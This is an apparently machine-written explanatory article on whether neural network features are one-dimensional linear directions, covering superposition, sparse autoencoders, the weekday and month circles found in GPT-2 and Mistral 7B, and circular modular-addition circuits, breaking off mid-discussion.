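# Multidimensional and nonlinear representations as counterexamples to one-dimensional linear features

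## What it means for a network to represent a concept as a direction

The linear representation hypothesis holds that each concept an artificial neural network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog", corresponds to one direction in the space of the network's internal states. Many tools in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its inner workings, rely on this assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

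Since 2024, researchers have described representations that do not seem to fit the hypothesis. One group found that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year around circles, which take up a plane rather than a line. The group also proposed a test for features that have several dimensions and do not split into one-dimensional parts. Certain recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, record an item's position in a vector's length rather than its direction. People have meant different things by the hypothesis, so how much these findings count against it depends on the version.

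### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. The numbers at one layer for a given input are called the layer's activations. A list of two numbers can be treated as a point in a plane, and a list of three as a point in ordinary space. The same geometry holds for longer lists, so each list of 768 numbers in the language model GPT-2 Small is a point in a 768-dimensional activation space. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to.

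A vector is the arrow from the origin to such a point. The vector (3, 4) has magnitude 5 and points the same way as (0.6, 0.8), which has magnitude 1. The vector (6, 8) has the same direction as (3, 4) and twice its magnitude. A one-dimensional feature has a single fixed direction, and only its strength, a single number, varies from input to input. "One-dimensional" describes the feature, not the number of dimensions in the space. Newcomers often confuse the two, and the forum post *one dimensional vs multi dimensional features* is devoted to this distinction. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding a few directions. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the floor of a room, which contains (2, 5, 0) but not (2, 5, 1). A multidimensional feature needs two or more numbers to state its value, and its values fill part of a subspace.

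A direction need not line up with a single neuron, that is, with a single entry in the list of activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. If one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost.

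### The definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*

The idea that directions carry meaning goes back at least to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software assigned to single words. In a famous example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed near the vector for "queen". This arithmetic didn't work for every analogy. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies on the usual test and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

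Most later work takes its definition from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from Anthropic and Harvard. They call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. Each feature has its own direction W and, on a given input, a strength x. The hidden state h is then the sum of strength times direction:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

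Suppose a layer has only two neurons and represents "cat" as the direction (1, 0) and "happy" as the direction (0.6, 0.8). If "cat" has strength 2 and "happy" has strength 3 in a text, the layer's activations are 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4).

Only this last step is linear. The network may need many nonlinear steps to work out whether a text is about a cat, and the hypothesis concerns the format in which it then holds the answer. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whether the hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a feature. They considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They had the third in mind when writing and admitted that it is slightly circular.

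Elhage and colleagues argue that networks should represent features as directions, partly because of how networks are built. A layer begins with weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers to extract. Template matching, the most obvious computation for a neuron, also produces a linear output, since the neuron fires more strongly as the match improves. A network that keeps features in separate directions may also generalise better to new combinations of them. Elhage and colleagues concede that one can construct nonlinear codes and decode them, but they remark that even these can be interpreted as linear codes with more unusual features, which hints that the hypothesis might be hard to refute.

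### Probes and interventions

The standard tool for reading a feature is a linear probe, a list of weights fitted on labelled examples. Multiplying each entry of an activation by the matching weight and adding the results gives a single number. In the example above, the simplest probe for "cat" is the cat direction, (1, 0). It returns 3.8 instead of the true strength, 2, because the happy direction also has a first entry of 0.6, which adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A better probe is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the happy direction and returns 3.8 − 1.8 = 2. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a cat and happiness example to distinguish the representation vector, which the network adds when the feature is present, from the probe vector, which recovers the feature's strength. Researchers often confuse the two.

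A probe's accuracy depends as much on the chosen feature as on the network. Lee and colleagues describe an early case, a small transformer that other researchers had trained on move records of the board game Othello. The network represents the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99% accuracy. Probes for "this square holds a black stone" or "a white stone" reached only 62–75%, which could be mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code.

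A probe can detect a concept even when the network arguably has no single feature for it. A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, describes a network that represents coloured shapes as whole combinations. If the network has one neuron each for red circles, red squares, green circles and green squares, the probe (1, 1, 0, 0) detects red perfectly. Yet it would be odd to say that the network has a feature for red, because the probe detects red by adding the network's separate features for red circles and red squares.

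To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change an activation in the middle of a run and watch the output. Steering adds a chosen vector, and patching swaps in all or part of an activation from a run on a different input. Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) from (3.8, 2.4) leaves (1.8, 2.4), which is "happy" at strength 3 with no "cat". Subtracting twice the probe vector instead gives (1.8, 3.9), where "cat" reads about −1.1 and "happy" rises to almost 4.9, so a vector that works well as a probe can work badly for steering. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) criticizes much current practice on this point. Its example is a well-known study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests, which estimated one vector and used it both as a displacement to add, where its length matters, and as a line to remove, where only its direction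 matters. Both operations worked, but they act on different mathematical objects, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Shi and colleagues grade such evidence on a scale of six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them. At the highest, a description of the network in terms of its features predicts how the network will respond to changes that the description was not fitted to. A successful probe supports a claim near the lowest level, and showing that the network uses a feature requires an intervention.

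### Superposition

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a high-dimensional space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

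Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, the kind of leakage that spoiled the naive cat probe. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, at strength 2, the hidden state is (2, 0), and reading along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU, a common nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns this into 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. But if all three are active at equal strength, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), which is the same hidden state as when no feature is active.

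The scheme therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks adopted it only under that condition when trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

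The idea can extend to features with more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a version in which the hidden state is a sum of features, each of which can occupy a small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for directions

With a probe, the researcher has to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without labels. It is a small separate network, trained on a large collection of activations from the model under study, with a single task: rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. The encoder E turns an activation h into a long list of strengths, a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the decoder D multiplies each remaining strength by its dictionary element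 and adds up the results. Engels and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

‖h − D·ReLU(E·h)‖² + λ × (number of nonzero strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many elements, and λ sets the trade-off between them. In practice, a smoother penalty replaces the count, because training requires a quantity that changes gradually.

A dictionary with the elements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is 2λ for the first, which uses two elements, and λ for the second, which uses one, so training favours the second. If the model adds up a few directions per input, this penalty should push the dictionary towards those directions.

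These dictionaries have turned up many interpretable elements. The best known is a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet; when researchers raised its strength, the model's answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. But the method restricts each dictionary element to one dimension. Each element is a fixed direction with a strength that is never negative, so the autoencoder would need several elements to cover a feature that occupies a plane.

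### Some features or all of them

The 2022 definition leaves open how many features it covers. Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with separating two readings in 2024. In the strong form, networks represent all of their features as linear directions. In the weak form, they represent some of them that way, in practice a great many. A complete list of directions would cover everything a model represents if the strong form holds, but if only the weak form holds, even a list of millions could leave out something important.

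One solid counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to test, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis at all. A positive result for one model does not carry over to its successor, and a positive result for one feature does not carry over to another, even when two studies give the feature the same name. One study of "gender" looked at word pairs such as king and queen, while another looked at biased assumptions in sentences about nurses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list the idea first among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

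### Two claims inside one definition

The work on weekday circles exposed a second ambiguity. An early version of the paper by Engels and colleagues led interpretability researchers to discuss the difference between multidimensional and nonlinear features. In response, Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models*, revisited the old definition in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He objected that it "conflates two importantly different claims", namely that features are one-dimensional objects and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, whatever their dimension. *Toy Models* had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, but it never appeared.

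Olah gave two conditions for the second claim. Composition as addition means that when several features are present, the network represents them by the sum of their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that when a feature grows stronger, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction.

A feature can meet both conditions without being one-dimensional. For example, a network could store hue on a circle, with red at (1, 0), orange 30 degrees further round at (0.87, 0.5) and yellow at (0.5, 0.87). An orange twice as intense would be at (1.73, 1). Each hue has its own ray from the origin, and distance along the ray represents intensity. The vector for a colour adds to the vectors for other features as usual. Someone interested only in orange can still probe for it or steer with it, because orange behaves like a one-dimensional feature along its ray. Olah noted, though, that none of these rays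 is privileged. Counting each as a separate feature would give infinitely many features.

Conversely, a feature can be one-dimensional and fail intensity as scaling, at least in theory. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that code for the presence of something from features that code for a value, such as a map coordinate or the cosine of an angle. A value-coding feature may lie on a straight line, but doubling a vector that represents a cosine gives a different cosine, and possibly an impossible one, since no cosine exceeds 1. Neither of the two claims therefore implies the other.

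Olah thought the mathematical claim was the deeper of the two and that its failure would hurt interpretability more. Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction in a later version of their paper. There they describe the hypothesis as two claims: that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and that the model's state is a sparse sum of those representations. They dispute only the first. They write that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace is not a line. Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from geometry alone. An invertible linear map takes lines to lines and planes to planes, so the word "linear" applies to planes as well as it does to lines.

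Olah also suggested a third condition, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. This condition follows from the other two for well-separated one-dimensional features, but not for points on a curve, because neighbouring points are nearly parallel by design. In the hue example, a probe for orange responds to an equally strong red at 87% of full strength.

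Even one-dimensional features can fail this test, depending on how they are arranged. Shi and colleagues consider two features stored as opposite directions on a single line, so that h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is either on or off. Addition and scaling both hold. A ReLU decoder recovers the two features almost perfectly when they rarely occur together, but the best linear decoder never explains more than half of the variation in either. Garg and colleagues show more generally that if k features can be active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k, while a linear one needs nearly k squared.

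*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) explains why the stricter standard matters in practice. If a linear function recovers each feature's value with a small error on every input, a few neurons can compute "cat and happy" from "cat" and "happy", and the result can be read in the same way. A feature may be hard for later layers to build on if a flat boundary merely separates the inputs that have it from those that lack it.

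Distinguishing these claims lets us say which of them a given counterexample would refute. None of the cases below counts against the weak form, which requires only that some features be directions.

| What an experiment would have to show | Claim it breaks | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A feature fills part of a plane and does not split into simpler parts, as with the weekday circle | Every feature is one-dimensional | Addition and scaling |
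| A direction carries a value, such as a coordinate, instead of a strength | Intensity as scaling | One-dimensionality and linear readability |
| A vector's magnitude carries a token's position, as in an onion representation | Intensity as scaling, and the idea that position has a direction of its own | Composition as addition |
| A feature's vector changes with the other features present | Composition as addition | Scaling, for each feature alone |
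| Only a nonlinear function recovers the feature | Linear readability | Addition and scaling |

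## When a feature with several dimensions cannot be split into simpler ones

Two one-dimensional features, the horizontal and vertical coordinates, can describe any arrangement of points in a plane, including a circle of weekdays. Showing that a feature really has several dimensions therefore requires a criterion that distinguishes it from one-dimensional features that are merely plotted together. Engels and colleagues proposed one, along with a search method that found circles of calendar terms in two language models.

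### Separable features and mixtures

They define a d-dimensional feature broadly, as any function that assigns d numbers to each input in some subset of the possible inputs. The feature is active on that subset. For example, a function that maps every integer token to its value is a one-dimensional feature, active only on integers. Some inputs are more common than others, so the feature's values have a probability distribution p, which one can picture as a cloud of points in d-dimensional space.

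A feature is reducible if it is possible to rotate and shift this cloud, and then divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b, so that the feature is either separable or a mixture. It is separable if the two groups are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

Knowing a then gives no information about b. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example. The two numbers always occur together, but each varies without regard to the other, so they need not belong to one feature. (Real place names fit this only roughly, since continents are not rectangles.)

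A feature is a mixture if part of the cloud needs fewer dimensions and the rest lies elsewhere:

p(a, b) = w · p₁(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

Here δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, so the coordinates in a are enough to describe a share w of the points. The two parts of the cloud never overlap. For example, a "one-hot" code for dog breeds puts poodle at (1, 0, 0), beagle at (0, 1, 0) and husky at (0, 0, 1). If every dog in the data has one breed, this three-dimensional feature amounts to three one-dimensional features, only one of which is active for each dog.

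A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. Its values should span the whole plane or higher-dimensional space and describe one thing, not two unrelated things that appear together.

The independence half of this definition has a long history in signal processing. Independent subspace analysis, as described in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, starts from recordings that mix several hidden, possibly multidimensional sources. The goal is to find groups of coordinates that share no information with one another. Even a perfect solution does not determine the order of the sources or the rotation within each group, so no particular pair of axes within a two-dimensional source is the correct one. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) already uses the phrase "irreducible independent subspaces"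 and traces related work back to 2000. Independent subspace analysis has no equivalent of the mixture condition, since it treats every source as always present. The mixture condition matters for language models because most of their features are inactive on most inputs.

### A square and a heptagon

Two small examples show how the definition works and where it goes wrong. Both need a measure of dependence. The entropy H of a quantity is the average of −log₂ of the probabilities of its values, in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between a and b is

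I(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − H(a, b)

It is zero exactly when a and b are independent.

A feature might have four equally likely values at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each coordinate has 1 bit of entropy and the four corners together have 2 bits, so the mutual information between the coordinates is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The feature therefore separates into two yes-or-no features, such as "in French" and "formal". The mutual information depends on the choice of axes. If the square is rotated by 45°, each coordinate has three possible values, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The mutual information is then 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit, and for most other angles it is 2 bits. The definition allows any rotation, so whether a feature counts as separable doesn't depend on its original angle.

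Seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, one for each day of the week, have log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of entropy. At most angles, all seven points differ in both coordinates, so the mutual information between the coordinates is also 2.81 bits. It is lowest when one corner lies on the horizontal axis and the other six form three pairs, each with a shared horizontal coordinate. That coordinate then has four possible values, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7 and an entropy of 1.95 bits. The vertical coordinate still has seven different values, so the mutual information is 1.95 + 2.81 − 2.81 = 1.95 bits. No rotation produces such pairs along both axes at once, so 1.95 bits is the minimum and the heptagon is far from separable.

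The weekday heptagon is nevertheless a mixture. If we draw a line through any two corners, then rotate and shift the picture so that b = 0 along that line, two sevenths of the points need only one coordinate and the other five sevenths lie off the line, as in the formula. By the strict definition, the heptagon is therefore reducible, and so is any other feature with a finite number of values.

Noise produces the opposite error. Real activations scatter, so each corner becomes a small cluster, and no line contains any fixed share of the points. The heptagon then no longer counts as a mixture, but neither does the one-hot code for dog breeds, which the definition was supposed to exclude. Exact independence is just as easily broken. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close a feature is to being reducible.

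### The two indices

The separability index is the least mutual information that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

A low value means that the feature nearly separates. The square has an index of 0 and the heptagon one of 1.95.

The ε-mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε · √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here v is a direction and c a shift, and in a plane the equation v · f + c = 0 describes a line. The expression under the root is the average squared distance from that line (if v has length 1), so a point counts as "on the line" if its distance is less than ε times the typical distance. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. A high index means the feature resembles a mixture. In an example from *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a reader's online summary, a supposed two-dimensional feature uses only its first direction on 60%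 of tokens and only its second on the other 40%. If v is the second direction, v · f is zero on 60% of the tokens, so the index is 0.6.

The index is 0.5 for the square, because a line along one side contains two of the four corners. For the heptagon it is 2/7, or about 0.29, because no band of the permitted width contains more than two corners. For points spread evenly around a whole circle it is about 0.22, and the band that contains the most points lies just inside the circle's edge. The strict definition groups the heptagon with one-hot codes, but the heptagon's index is much closer to that of a continuous ring.

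The indices have to be approximated for real data. For S, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and estimate the mutual information from the cell counts. For M, they replace the sharp edge of the band with a gradual one, then sharpen it as they adjust v and c over 10,000 small steps.

The paper tests both indices on artificial clouds. A reducible cloud had an M of 0.64 and an S of 0.37 bits, compared with 0.18 and 2.68 bits for an irreducible one. Other cases are less clear. The paper labels a cloud with an M of 0.26 and an S of 0.25 bits "irreducible", then describes it as likely to be both separable and a mixture. Neither index has a fixed threshold, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing candidates.

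### Superposition with matrices in place of vectors

The original superposition hypothesis treats a hidden state x as a sum of one-dimensional features, each multiplied by its own vector. In the revised version each feature f is irreducible and has a small number of dimensions, and a matrix V takes the place of the vector:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

The columns of V span the feature's subspace. Suppose a network with a three-dimensional hidden state stores the weekday in the plane of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with Monday at an angle of zero. Tuesday is a seventh of a turn from Monday, so its coordinates in the plane are (0.62, 0.78). If a second, one-dimensional feature lies along (0, 0, 1) and has strength 2, the hidden state for Tuesday is (0.62, 0.78, 2).

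The subspaces must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector from one and any unit vector from another must be no larger than a small number δ. Engels and colleagues call their hypothesis stricter than the original because a multidimensional feature can be rewritten as several one-dimensional ones, but not the other way round. For instance, the weekday circle fits the original formula as a "cosine of the day" plus a "sine of the day", although neither means much alone and each constrains the other. The original hypothesis sets no limit on how much its features may depend on one another. An earlier version of the paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024), explicitly required different features to be independent whenever they were active together. The published version omits that explicit requirement from the hypothesis.

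Subspaces take up more room than single directions. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly perpendicular subspaces that fit in a network's activation space still grows exponentially with the size of that space. But the exponent in their guaranteed minimum shrinks with the square of the largest feature's dimension. Their upper limit is exponentially higher, so we don't know how much using planes reduces the number of features that fit. If the true number is close to the guaranteed minimum, a network could fit far more features by giving each one as few dimensions as possible.

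### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

Engels and colleagues argue that an irreducible feature should be recognisable in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, even though each dictionary element is a single direction. If only two elements covered the plane of a circle, the autoencoder would have to use both on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With more elements available, training should spread many of them around the circle, so that one or a few nearby elements can represent any given point.

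Small experiments by Engels and colleagues support this. They trained autoencoders on points from a single circle. With two elements, both were active on every input, and the autoencoder had to shift its origin to reach the whole circle because strengths can't be negative. With ten elements, only some were active at a time, and the sparsity penalty fell from 1.93 to about 1.27. The elements spread out around the circle, with no natural choice of directions. For the search, it is enough that elements belonging to the same feature form a group.

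The search has four steps.

1. Group dictionary elements that point in similar directions. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.
2. Run the autoencoder on a large set of activations and rebuild each one from a single group, with all other elements set to zero. Skip any activation on which no element of the group is active.
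3. Project the rebuilt activations onto planes, using principal component analysis (PCA). This finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on.
4. Inspect the projections by eye or compute the two indices.

The first step can recover a whole circle because it groups elements through chains of similar pairs. On a regular heptagon, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two places apart −0.22, and days three places apart −0.90, so Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. Linking all pairs above a threshold of 0.5 still puts all seven days in one group, because Monday connects to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, Wednesday to Thursday, and so on. At a threshold of 0.7, no days would be linked, and each would form its own group. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern in Mistral 7B, a language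 model with about seven billion parameters. A low threshold merged everything into one giant group, a high one isolated every element, and the weekday group appeared in between.

To test the procedure on data with a known answer, they also built a ten-dimensional dataset in which each point came from one of two circles in perpendicular planes, and trained an autoencoder with 64 elements on it. The active elements lined up almost exactly with one plane or the other, and the procedure recovered both circles. This was easier than finding such features in a real model, because the researchers had set the algorithm to find two groups.

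### Days, months and years

Engels and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with about 25,000 dictionary elements, trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They sorted the elements into 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly 500 of them. Three contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order.

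For Mistral 7B they trained their own autoencoders, with 65,536 elements each, on more than a billion tokens. That was too many elements for the clustering method they had used on GPT-2, so they linked each element to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a similarity below 0.5. At layer 8 this gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected around 2,000 and found the days and the months again, but no circle of years. The Mistral circles had some extra entries. A "weekend" region lay between Saturday and Sunday, and tokens for "winter" fell between December and January. (Whether times of day also fall between neighbouring weekdays is a question for later experiments.)

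The calendar order is unlikely to be luck. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven points can go around a ring in 360 orders, and twelve points in almost 20 million. The selection method partly explains the result, though. *Notes on Geometry Papers* points out that the procedure keeps only tokens that activate the cluster, so the main differences left among weekday tokens will probably concern which day it is.

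The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked intensity, meaning how strongly the cluster as a whole was active, and intensity also set the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues therefore think the overall shape is best seen as a cone. In idealised form, a day at angle θ and intensity s sits at

s · (1, cos θ, sin θ)

With Monday at angle zero again, Tuesday is at (1, 0.62, 0.78) when s is 1 and at (2, 1.25, 1.56) when s is 2. Doubling s doubles the vector's length without changing its direction, so the cone meets Olah's condition that intensity corresponds to scaling, even though its cross-section is a circle.

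In the plane where the circle is clearest, GPT-2's weekday cluster had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most GPT-2 clusters have a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, so the weekdays stand out mainly because they are hard to separate. Both scores are far from those of a perfect heptagon, which are 1.95 and 0.29. Nearly half of the weekday points lie in one narrow band, almost the same share as for a square. The cone may be part of the reason, because weakly active tokens sit near its tip, which projects to the centre of the circle, and any band through the centre includes them.

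To compare all 1,000 clusters, Engels and colleagues computed both indices in up to four planes for each (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5), averaged the results, and multiplied S by 1 − M. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another ranking used each cluster's better position in two separate lists. There the weekdays ranked 8th and the years 12th, but the months dropped to 105th. The researchers had already found the three circles by eye, so the ranks confirm that the indices score shapes highly when people have already picked them out. The ranks are weaker evidence of how well the indices would find new ones.

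### Few clear cases

Eight clusters scored higher than the weekdays, but none is as clear an example. Two of the top-ranked clusters, for the token "such" and the token "B", showed some grouping by the next token, which might reflect the model's predictions about the rest of the text. Inspecting about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B turned up nothing as convincing as the days and months.

Engels and colleagues offer several explanations for this shortage. They may have failed to recognise what some high-scoring clusters represent, their clustering may be too weak, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or few multidimensional features may exist. They suggest improving the clustering by also considering how often two elements are active on the same tokens. So far, the search supports the existence of irreducible features much better than it supports the revised superposition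 hypothesis, which describes the entire hidden state.

### Testing one plane at a time

The indices cover only two dimensions at a time, and a plane can give a misleading view of a larger arrangement. Suppose a network gives each day of the week its own perpendicular direction in seven dimensions, a one-hot code like the one for dog breeds. For any chosen day, the other six have a zero in its coordinate, so the mixture index is 6/7. Yet the same seven points, projected onto a suitable plane, form a regular heptagon with an index of 2/7. PCA would not single out that plane if the points varied equally in all seven directions. A circle in the leading components therefore shows that the points vary more in that plane than in the remaining directions, though they may still vary in those directions.

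The opposite mistake is also possible. Four corners of a cube, no two of which share an edge, form a square when viewed along any of the cube's axes, and that square has a separability index of zero. In three dimensions, however, any two coordinates determine the third, and no rotation reduces the mutual information below 0.81 bits.

Some evidence suggests that calendar words have structure outside the plane. Prieto and colleagues studied them in BOWS, their simplified setting in which the features are words. Both the days and the months departed from a flat circle. The departure was clearer for the months, which rose and fell along a third principal component.

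Such extra dimensions leave room for a rival description. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every representation is a sum of a few "atoms", fixed directions with strengths that are never negative. They prove that if a dictionary of atoms describes the representations with at most K atoms per input, and the inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, then no other dictionary can describe the same representations with fewer atoms per input. Under the same conditions, any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K atoms for some inputs. On this view, the days of the week could be seven atoms, with only one active at a time.

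But the theory also requires any 2K atoms to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If K is 2, seven weekday atoms need at least four dimensions, and a larger K raises that number. A perfectly flat circle would rule this description out, but the description might still hold if the circle is only the most visible part of a higher-dimensional arrangement. The two-dimensional indices cannot show which is the case.

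### Statistical and causal ways of splitting a feature

Both indices depend on which inputs occur and how often, not on how the network uses the feature. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud always becomes separable after a suitable rotation. If a network stored people's height and weight on perpendicular axes, and the two were correlated with a Gaussian distribution, the independent axes would be combinations such as "overall size". Later layers might still use height alone, in which case the indices would correctly classify the feature as reducible but split it into the wrong parts.

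Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on computation instead. For a given set of prompts, a part of the activation is a "representation space" if patching in that part from another prompt in the set always changes the model's answer to the other prompt's answer. A representation is multidimensional if the smallest such space has more than one dimension. It is reducible if one can divide the space into two perpendicular pieces, run the rest of the model on each piece separately, and add the outputs to get the same answer as before.

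This definition would tie a feature's dimensions to their effect on the output, but it would also require the researcher to choose a task and prompts in advance. Engels and colleagues preferred the statistical definition because it allows a search without labels. They tested the calendar circles separately, by intervening on them while models answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

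## Whether models calculate with the weekday and month circles

A model might use a circle in its activations for arithmetic, as a person can use a clock face to add hours. If Monday is at 0° and each day is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, after the one before, Friday is at 205.7°. Adding three days, or 154.3°, gives 360°, which is the same position as 0°, so three days after Friday is Monday. This is modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, Friday is 4, and 4 + 3 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 7.

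The model might use the circle only to store weekdays and months, and convert them into another form before adding. Small networks show how addition on a circle can work, and two sets of experiments test whether language models add this way.

### Addition by angles in small networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on nothing but addition modulo 113. It saw 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised them. Only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it also answer nearly all the other pairs correctly. When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it places each input number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. They concluded that it then combines the coordinates of the two inputs by the school formulas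 for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

In the weekday example, Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43) and a turn of three days is (−0.90, 0.43). The first formula gives 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 and the second gives 0.39 − 0.39 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the point for Monday. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other four days score below zero.

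With 113 numbers on one circle, two wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore uses five circles with different values of k and adds up the scores, so that only the right answer scores high on all of them. The sines and cosines for the five circles occupy ten directions in the space of neuron activations. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the network's error fell by half. When they removed the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

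Even small networks like these can add in different ways when their inputs lie on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the "clock" and describes a second one, the "pizza", which averages the two input points. On an ordinary clock face, the average of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the average of 1 and 5. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The method fails for opposite numbers because they always average to the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's output scores are therefore the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. In one network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation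 in the output scores and the clock formula about 75%.

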